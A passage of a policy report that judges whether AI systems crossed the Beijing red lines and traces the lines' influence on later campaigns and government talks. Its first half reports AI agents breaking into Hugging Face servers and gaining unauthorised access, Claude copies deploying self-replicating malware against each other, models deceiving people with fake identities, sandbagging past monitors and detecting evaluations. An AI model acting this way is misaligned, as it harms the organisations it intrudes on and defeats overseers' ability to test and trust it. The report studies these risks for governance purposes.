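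The Beijing line limits what an "AI system" can do, but hundreds of agents did this together. If a regulator judged each agent separately, a large enough group could cause a disaster without any one of them crossing the line. It makes more sense to treat agents that pool their work as one system.

Whether the loss was "serious" is more doubtful. The intrusion exposed private information and must have taken Hugging Face time and money to investigate, but that is far less serious than, say, shutting down a hospital. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

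That restraint is evidence of what the agents tend to do, but the Beijing line is about what they are able to do. Agents that can run code on dozens of a company's servers could probably also delete the files on them, since that is usually easier than breaking in. On a strict reading, the incident therefore shows that the line was crossed, even though the agents did limited damage. A lenient reader would not consider it crossed until an attack caused serious losses or was carried out by a model with its normal safeguards.

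Anthropic found similar incidents in its own tests, but they are weaker evidence of autonomy. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner, the test environment was connected to the internet, and the models treated real organisations' systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic said the safeguards on its public models would have blocked these actions.

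Controlled tests also show rapid progress. In 2025 models still struggled with simulated attacks that required success at several stages, according to AISI. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that by May 2026 a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos had completed both of the institute's simulated networks, one in six of ten attempts and the other in three of ten.

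### Power seeking

The Hugging Face agents also gained access that nobody had given them. Whether they "unduly" increased their power depends on how one measures power, and there are at least three reasonable ways to do it:

- By permission, the increase was undue, because the agents had no right to use the internet or another company's servers.
- By size, it was probably not, because control of one system and some access to others is small compared with what a government or large company has.
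- By purpose, it is unclear, because the agents wanted the access to pass a test, but an AI system can seek power as a step towards almost any goal.

Even the size of an increase in power is hard to measure. Evaluators could count the servers and passwords an agent has acquired, but they have no common unit for adding these to money or influence over people. They would also need to know how much access the task required, and someone would have to decide who was entitled to grant more.

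Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the American government's main AI agency, argued in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that the agents in the incident followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. But they did not treat humans as obstacles or aim to take over completely. Regulators might measure undue power seeking by looking for these two features, but they would have to infer them from what agents write and do, and by the time both were obvious it could be too late to respond.

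An experiment at Anthropic raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Researchers gave three copies of a Claude model conflicting tasks on shared software, and the copies deployed self-replicating malware against one another, according to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*. Each copy was trying to control something it needed for its task. Observers could disagree about whether this was a struggle for power or the result of badly designed instructions.

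If "unduly" means "without permission", AI systems crossed this line in July 2026. Under the more lenient reading, which depends on the size of the gain, we can't tell whether they crossed it, because there is no agreement on how large the gain must be.

### Deception

A model that recognises a test can behave differently in it. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, published on 3 November 2026. They tested whether six models respect warnings, and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records from OpenAI's programming tool. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test runs, but in only 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of cases from real use.

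All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, whereas people usually fear that models will behave better when tested. Success depended on what a model thought the researchers were measuring. When it guessed correctly that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, it succeeded 22.8 per cent of the time, presumably because it took the warnings for a trick. The researchers cautioned that the test and the real cases matched only approximately, and that six models is a small sample.

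The Beijing line prohibits systems that can "cause" their designers to misunderstand them, even without intent to deceive. If OpenAI had relied on this test alone, it would have misjudged all six models. But the error would have been about how well they respect warnings, which the other Beijing lines don't cover, and it would have made the models seem less safe than they were.

Hiding a dangerous ability would be more directly relevant. AISI found that models can underperform on dangerous tasks when told to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors. It had not caught any model doing this unprompted during testing.

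Developers try to catch such behaviour partly by reading a model's written reasoning, but this is becoming less dependable. OpenAI researchers compared models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and found that newer ones can increasingly solve hard problems without writing down the steps, according to Inc. Russia. They attributed this partly to training methods and to the cost of long reasoning. They also stressed that a model being able to change its written reasoning doesn't prove it intends to deceive, and in some tests the models that were more able to do so were no better at evading monitoring. They advised checking actions, results and internal processes as well.

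Government researchers similarly found that many of the properties that let people catch an agent's misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

AI systems have deceived people. Liu and Gold report in *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident* that Anthropic's most advanced model used fake identities to deceive real people during testing by AISI. Infobae reports that OpenAI's own audits found models inventing records without telling the user. Neither case clearly crosses the Beijing line, because the people deceived were apparently not designers or regulators, and the developers or testers found out.

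If a system consistently fooled its designers, they would have no evidence that it had, so the lack of a confirmed case is less reassuring for this line than for the others. On the lenient reading, nobody has shown that a system has crossed the line, and even on the strict reading it is unclear whether one has.

### Who declares a line crossed?

IDAIS's Beijing text mentions regulators, an international audit and multilateral institutions, but doesn't make any of them responsible for declaring that a system has crossed a line. In practice, each developer judges its own systems. According to Inc. Russia, AISI's letter to the prime minister said that developers set their own acceptable level of danger and that outsiders often can't check whether they keep to it. The institute planned to propose standards within weeks, but these would be voluntary.

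OpenAI asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, but only for the period 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, from the company's own account, that OpenAI had missed several warning signs in the weeks before the attack. The outside investigation therefore left out much of the period in which OpenAI might have prevented the attack.

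On self-improvement, an outsider has disagreed with Anthropic. Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's safety policy and thought the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had "already been crossed", Zvi reports. METR cannot enforce that opinion, and other experts could not fully check it because Anthropic had removed some of the key findings from the published report.

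A developer may also not know what its systems have done. In August 2026 Anthropic discovered an incident from January that its first search, through about 141,000 records, had missed. Anthropic says it then widened the search to roughly 481 million records. An outside judge would have depended on the same records. Both Anthropic and OpenAI deserve credit for publishing incidents that embarrassed them.

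There is no official judge of the Beijing lines, so anyone who applies them has to choose how to interpret them. The table gives the verdicts that the evidence to December 2026 seems to support. "Not shown" is a weaker verdict than "not crossed", and a developer could not rely on it under the Beijing rule, which requires proof that a system will stay within the lines.

| Line | Strict reading | Lenient reading | Who produced the main evidence |
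|---|---|---|---|
| Replication | Crossed in 2024 | Not shown | University and other outside researchers, AISI, Anthropic |
| Improvement | Probably crossed, for small improvements | Not crossed, because people still direct the research | Developers, with one outside investigation |
| Power seeking | Crossed, if "unduly" means "without permission" | No verdict without an agreed measure | Developers, with one outside investigation |
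| Weapon development | Probably crossed for biology | Not shown | Outside researchers and AISI |
| Cyberattacks | Crossed in July 2026 | Not shown, because the reported harm was limited | Developers, the victim and outside investigators |
| Deception | Unclear | Not shown | OpenAI and AISI |

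## What did governments and later campaigns take from the statements?

Between March 2024 and December 2026, ministers, presidents and campaigners talked about limits on AI that resemble the Beijing red lines. The resemblance doesn't show that they got the idea from IDAIS, because others were warning about the same dangers at the same time. Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety policies covering weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous AI before the Beijing meeting. Governments had also singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology at the British summit in November 2023.

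### How to tell whether a statement had influence

Five kinds of evidence could link an IDAIS statement to a later text. From strongest to weakest, they are:

1. Citation: the later text names the statement.
2. Shared wording: the later text repeats an unusual phrase that its writers are unlikely to have found elsewhere.
3. Shared authors: someone who signed the statement also worked on the later text.
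4. Testimony: someone involved says that a government used the statement. An official who drafted the policy would be a good witness. A founder of the dialogues would be a weaker one, since he might be repeating what polite officials had told him.
5. Timing: the later text simply came afterwards.

Even a citation shows only that the writers knew of the statement and found it useful to mention. They may have first decided what they wanted and then looked for authorities to support it.

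A missing citation is stronger evidence against influence in a campaign text than in a government text, because campaigners like to name eminent supporters, while diplomats rarely say where a phrase came from. Suppose that 8 in 10 campaign texts that draw on a scientists' statement cite it, but only 1 in 10 government texts do. If there was an even chance that the statement influenced a text, finding no citation lowers that chance to about 17 per cent for a campaign text, but only to about 47 per cent for a government text. The lack of citations in government texts is therefore poor evidence that the scientists had no effect.

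### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The best-documented influence is on the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter launched in September 2025 during the UN General Assembly. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, manage the campaign. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (CeSIA and The Future Society, 2025) urges governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

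By the summer of 2026, more than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations had signed. The signatories include all four IDAIS founders, as well as Geoffrey Hinton, Xue Lan and Mary Robinson. The Beijing Academy of AI, which co-hosted the Beijing meeting, and Z.ai signed as organisations.

Senior people from American AI companies, whose heads had signed none of the first four IDAIS statements, also signed the letter. They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, who is in charge of information security at Anthropic. They may have found it easier to sign than the Beijing statement, because it calls for government action and doesn't specify what their own companies would have to stop doing.

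The letter is short and doesn't mention any earlier statement. But in their answers to common questions on the same web page, the organisers cite the Beijing statement as one of several precedents, along with a UNESCO recommendation, the EU's AI Act and a Council of Europe treaty. They also give ten examples of possible red lines, four of which concern the behaviour of AI systems. The table compares these examples with the Beijing lines.

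| Beijing line | Nearest example from the Global Call | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | No systems capable of "replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization" | Allows small improvements, and no longer requires human assistance |
| Power seeking | None, though one example bans systems that people cannot immediately switch off after losing control | Limits the system's ability to resist, not the power it gains |
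| Weapon development | No deployment of systems that "facilitate" the development of weapons of mass destruction or violate the biological and chemical weapons conventions | Drops "substantially", and covers development as well as design |
| Cyberattacks | No "uncontrolled release" of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure | Replaces financial loss with damage to infrastructure, and allows a controlled release |
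| Deception | None about designers or regulators, though one example bans AI systems from posing as humans | Protects users instead of the people who test the system |

The organisers credit "high-level Chinese and US Scientists" for the example on replication. The example on weapons closely follows the Beijing line and mentions the same two conventions. This similarity, the citation and the shared signatories indicate that IDAIS strongly influenced the Global Call. They don't show that the campaign depended on IDAIS, since the organisers had other precedents and might have written a similar letter without it.

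The new wording adds "significantly" to the line on self-improvement, so it no longer covers a program that makes its own code one per cent faster. But the new wording also drops "substantially" from the weapons example, which could now cover a system that gives only trivial help.

The other six examples concern what people do with AI, which the Beijing lines don't restrict at all. They would forbid:

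- giving an AI system control over the launch of nuclear weapons
- using weapons that kill people without meaningful human control
- mass surveillance and social scoring
- passing off an AI system as a human
- generating child sexual abuse material or manipulating minors
- manipulating large populations with systems more persuasive than human experts

These examples partly address the criticism that warnings about future AI distract from present harms. They also bring the list closer to existing law, which mostly restricts how AI is used.

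### Why the Global Call has a deadline but no list

The organisers write that the campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines". They want scientists and diplomats to define the lines together. This is reasonable, since a treaty needs governments to agree, and governments would probably reject a finished list from two non-profits.

Leaving out a list also makes it easier to collect signatures. Suppose the letter had included all ten examples as demands, and each person approached had a 95 per cent chance of accepting each one, independently of the rest. Only about 60 per cent would have accepted all ten, so the organisers would have needed to approach about 500 otherwise willing people to get 300 signatures.

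An IDAIS group would probably have loosened a disputed example to keep everyone's signature. Someone who dislikes a clause in an open letter doesn't sign it, so the organisers can keep a precise demand if they are willing to lose some supporters. But those who sign have had no chance to improve the text, so their signatures are weaker evidence that they considered it carefully.

Signatories have even less control over the examples. The organisers updated their answers in 2026, and the page now mentions a report from that March, six months after the first people signed. The organisers warn that the answers may not reflect every signatory's views. A government could therefore cite the letter as the opinion of Hinton or Bengio, but it shouldn't cite the ten examples that way.

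The disadvantage of having no list is that success is hard to define. An agreement that only kept AI away from nuclear launch decisions would set a red line, and so would one covering all ten examples. A government could sign the narrower agreement and claim to have done what the letter asked.

The organisers have since tried to find out which lines people would support. They report six workshops in five countries in six months, and say that the same six areas of risk "surfaced independently" in each:

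- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

The first three largely overlap with the Beijing lines. But "independently" is probably too strong, because the same campaign convened the workshops and had already published examples covering most of these areas. Many participants would therefore have known what the organisers had in mind.

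### The Athens Roundtable

One of the six workshops was the closed session of the Athens Roundtable in London in December 2025. The Future Society describes the session as building on the Global Call, so any influence from IDAIS probably came mostly through the campaign. The evidence for direct influence is weak, because the dangers the experts discussed, such as self-replication and help with weapons, were by then common topics in AI policy.

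Instead of seeking a joint statement, the organisers of the session transcribed the discussions, removed the names and analysed the result using a software platform. The report could therefore include red lines that had notable support but not full consensus. Some are more specific than anything from Beijing. For example, participants discussed a ban on systems that update their own weights in real time, and a rule against giving advanced models direct access to the hardware they run on. An IDAIS group would have had to drop either proposal if a single participant had refused to sign it.

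Participants in the session also raised doubts about the route the Global Call had proposed three months earlier. They broadly agreed that taking smaller steps was more practical than waiting for an ambitious treaty. For instance, governments could write red lines into their AI purchasing contracts or into the rules for particular industries, and regulators could check whether AI companies keep to the limits in their own safety policies.

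For weapons, several participants preferred to extend existing treaties. International courts could interpret the bans on biological and chemical weapons as covering help from AI systems. The Beijing signatories had taken a similar approach by mentioning the two conventions in their red line on weapons. Extending treaties avoids negotiating a new one, but it does little about self-replication or deception, which no existing treaty covers.

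The participants thought the United States and China would have to coordinate before there could be a universal line on loss of control. They also expected governments and companies to claim that superficial human oversight was enough, arguing that winning the AI race was in everyone's interest. That would be a serious problem for the Beijing line on replication and improvement, which depends on what counts as human approval.

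### The Beijing guardrails project and the October 2026 letter

In January 2026, scholars in Beijing launched a research project called "Building Global Consensus on AI Guardrails". Zhang (2026) reports in the China Daily article *Global research project on AI guardrails launched in Beijing* that the researchers will map existing guardrails, identify where they agree and differ, and propose ways to build a global consensus and put it into practice. Wang Dong of Peking University said at the launch that countries still differ on how to assess risks and where to draw the boundaries for technology.

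The project shares IDAIS's aim of international agreement, but only its timing suggests that IDAIS influenced it. A guardrail is also a broader idea than a red line. For example, a rule that companies must monitor their systems after release is a guardrail, but it doesn't specify anything a system must never do. The mapping could still help the dialogues, because it might show which of the Beijing red lines governments have already written into their own rules.

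The letter that about 400 scientists signed in October 2026 is more closely connected to the dialogues, because Hinton and Bengio were among them. The signatories asked for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems capable of cyberattacks and to keep a register of serious incidents. They argued that voluntary commitments were not enough. A month earlier, six American technology companies had signed a White House accord that had no formal means of enforcement.

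IDAIS may have influenced the letter, but the evidence is weak. Parts of the letter resemble earlier IDAIS proposals. The Venice signatories wanted national authorities to report incidents to each other, and the London signatories wanted a legal compact on cyber-capable models. But that summer's incidents explain the letter better. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, so Hinton and Bengio would have had good reason to write about containment even if IDAIS had never met.

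The letter also differs from the Beijing statement in its approach. The letter's signatories wanted developers to isolate an advanced model from outside networks at first but didn't ask for a ban on building it, which fits a world where such models already exist.

### The Seoul ministerial statement

The first government text to resemble the Beijing lines came about ten weeks after the meeting. In May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union issued a statement at the AI summit in Seoul. They said they would work with companies to identify thresholds at which the risks from an AI model would be severe "without appropriate mitigations". They planned to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris.

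One phrase in the Seoul statement is close to the Beijing text. The ministers listed autonomous replication and adaptation "without explicit human approval or permission" among the sources of severe risk. The Beijing signatories had written "without explicit human approval and assistance" on the same subject. The four identical words in a row are more than one would expect if the ministers' staff had only been thinking about the same danger.

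This still doesn't prove influence. The phrase "autonomous replication and adaptation" came from AI safety researchers in 2023, and someone who wanted to limit it could easily have come up with "without explicit human approval" independently. Yoshua Bengio is another possible link, because he signed the Beijing statement and chaired the scientific report that governments received for the Seoul summit, though he didn't write the ministers' text. Overall, the evidence for influence is moderate, and stronger than for any other government text discussed here.

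Under the Beijing statement, a model that crosses a red line is unacceptable whatever the benefit. The ministers in Seoul changed this, so that a model that reaches one of their thresholds is a severe risk only if nobody has taken adequate precautions. For example, a model that could help a novice make a virus could reach the Seoul threshold and still be sold if its developer had safeguards that reliably blocked such requests.

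At the same summit, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. One was Zhipu AI, whose chief executive had signed the Beijing statement. "Intolerable" sounds more like a red line, but each company chose its own thresholds. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites these promises as evidence that the industry accepts the need for limits, and its organisers suggested that governments turn the promises into shared rules.

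The ministers' promise led to little. The statement from the Paris summit in February 2025 contained no shared thresholds, and the United States and Britain declined to sign it. China had not signed the ministers' statement in Seoul either, so even a successful follow-up would have left out one of the two countries IDAIS most wanted to bring together.

### China's position

Chinese leaders often say that AI must remain under human control, which is close to the purpose of several Beijing red lines, but this was official policy before the dialogues published anything. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced on 18 October 2023, called for AI to always remain under human control. The organisers of the Oxford meeting released the first IDAIS statement 13 days later. Similar language in later Chinese texts therefore doesn't show that the government learned the idea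 from the scientists.

Concern about loss of control became more prominent afterwards. In September 2025 the second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, a set of guidelines for industry and regulators, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The Shanghai statement on the same subject had come out two months earlier and may have influenced this change, but officials had probably begun work on the new version before the scientists met.

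The statements more plausibly reached governments through people involved in both the dialogues and policy. Xue Lan, who signed in Beijing, has chaired a government expert committee on AI governance since 2019. He and Andrew Yao are also among the people behind the China AI Safety and Development Association, which began work in February 2025 as a counterpart to Western AI safety institutes. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment have described how leading Chinese AI thinkers built the association. Both men can talk to officials without citing an IDAIS statement.

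The same facts are also consistent with the government influencing the dialogues. Xue was advising the government long before he signed, so he may have brought official concerns to the Beijing meeting as well as taking scientists' concerns back to officials. The evidence for a connection between the dialogues and Chinese policy is stronger than the evidence that any particular change resulted from it.

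The Chinese government and the scientists seem to be diverging on open-source AI. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi urged countries to use the opportunities of open-source AI and offered to help developing nations build their own capabilities. He warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Three months earlier, the London signatories had warned that nobody can take back an open-weight model after its release. The two positions differ in emphasis but are compatible if developers release only safe models.

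Chinese officials are nevertheless friendlier to international rules than American officials are. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, according to the Russian technology site CNews, China's representative called for restrictions and close cooperation on safety, while the American representative firmly opposed global governance of AI. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said this opposition would help some major powers keep their technological lead through monopoly. China therefore had commercial and diplomatic reasons to support global rules, as well as safety reasons, and a speech alone can't show which mattered more.

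### The American position and the talks with China

Donald Trump has rejected international regulation but has agreed to discuss it with China. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported in September 2026 that, while Trump was rejecting guardrails in public, the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue, although officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024. Days later, the White House said that a new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.

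Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained the plan in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the US and China to share good practices for testing advanced models before release. They had also agreed to set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents.

With such a hotline, Chinese officials could tell their American counterparts at once if a Chinese laboratory found that one of its AI agents had escaped and was using servers in California. The Americans would then be less likely to treat the intrusion as a deliberate attack. The Venice signatories had wanted something similar in 2024, but only the timing connects this hotline to IDAIS. Hotlines between rivals date from the Cold War, and Bessent gave the ordinary diplomatic reason for this one, preventing misunderstandings.

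Trump's statements changed within two days. On 19 November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. On 20 November he told reporters in Washington that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what these would be or when the countries would negotiate them.

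The two remarks are easier to reconcile if Trump objects to global institutions but not to a deal between two governments. A bilateral deal could include some of the IDAIS proposals, such as shared tests and incident reports, but not easily the international audits that the Beijing signatories wanted or the global body proposed in Venice.

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) describes another result of the Shenzhen meeting, quoting Bessent as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This is a red line in the ordinary sense, and leaders of rival powers agreed to it, but it isn't one of the Beijing lines, which don't deal with military command. A closer precedent is the November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

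The new pledge, like the scientists' red lines, is vaguely worded. "Major" may or may not cover a single drone strike, and "involved" could mean that an officer plans the attack or only presses a button. Eight days after Bessent's interview, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

The two governments also described the meeting differently. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) includes both Bessent's account and one from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". Xinhua's version is broader than Bessent's but less specific about military action. Without a joint text, it's hard to know what each side thinks it has promised.

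### Will the end-of-2026 deadline pass without an agreement?

By early December 2026, governments had apparently not reached the kind of international agreement on AI red lines proposed in the Global Call. The Shenzhen pledge doesn't qualify, because it covers only two countries and has no public enforcement mechanism.

The Global Call letter asks for an agreement with robust enforcement by the end of 2026. In their proposed next steps, the organisers set a more modest goal for that date: either the UN General Assembly would welcome a set of red lines and invite negotiations, or ministers from a group of willing countries would launch treaty talks. Neither appears to have happened.

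The General Assembly took up AI, but the outcome was a dispute about other matters. In late November one of its committees approved a draft resolution from Russia by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions according to the UN figures in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), or 42 according to Russian reports. The Russian news agency TASS reported that China, India and Brazil voted in favour. The United States and the European Union objected.

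The draft supports the UN's new scientific panel and its global dialogue on AI. It covers only civilian uses, and Western governments particularly disliked its passages on sharing technology, CNews reports. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December. Even if it passed, the resolution would address who should discuss AI and who should have access to it, but would not set out a list of prohibitions.

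Governments have also missed a 2026 deadline for autonomous weapons, one of the campaign's ten examples. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin by the end of the year. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting them at a conference in Geneva in November. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), the delegates instead agreed to spend two more years working on a possible accord, without committing to binding rules. Activists blamed Russia and the United States in particular.

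That result is a bad sign for the other red lines. Autonomous weapons have had an official forum for more than a decade, and most countries support a treaty. Self-replication and deception by AI systems have neither a negotiating forum nor a draft text.

Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They could publish their joint guardrails there, though tariffs were also undecided. A short text on testing or military command seems possible. A wider agreement with enforcement in the two weeks after the summit would be very surprising.

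Guterres seems to expect a longer wait too. On 24 November he asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). That would move the target to late 2027. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor would have to persuade governments to meet it.
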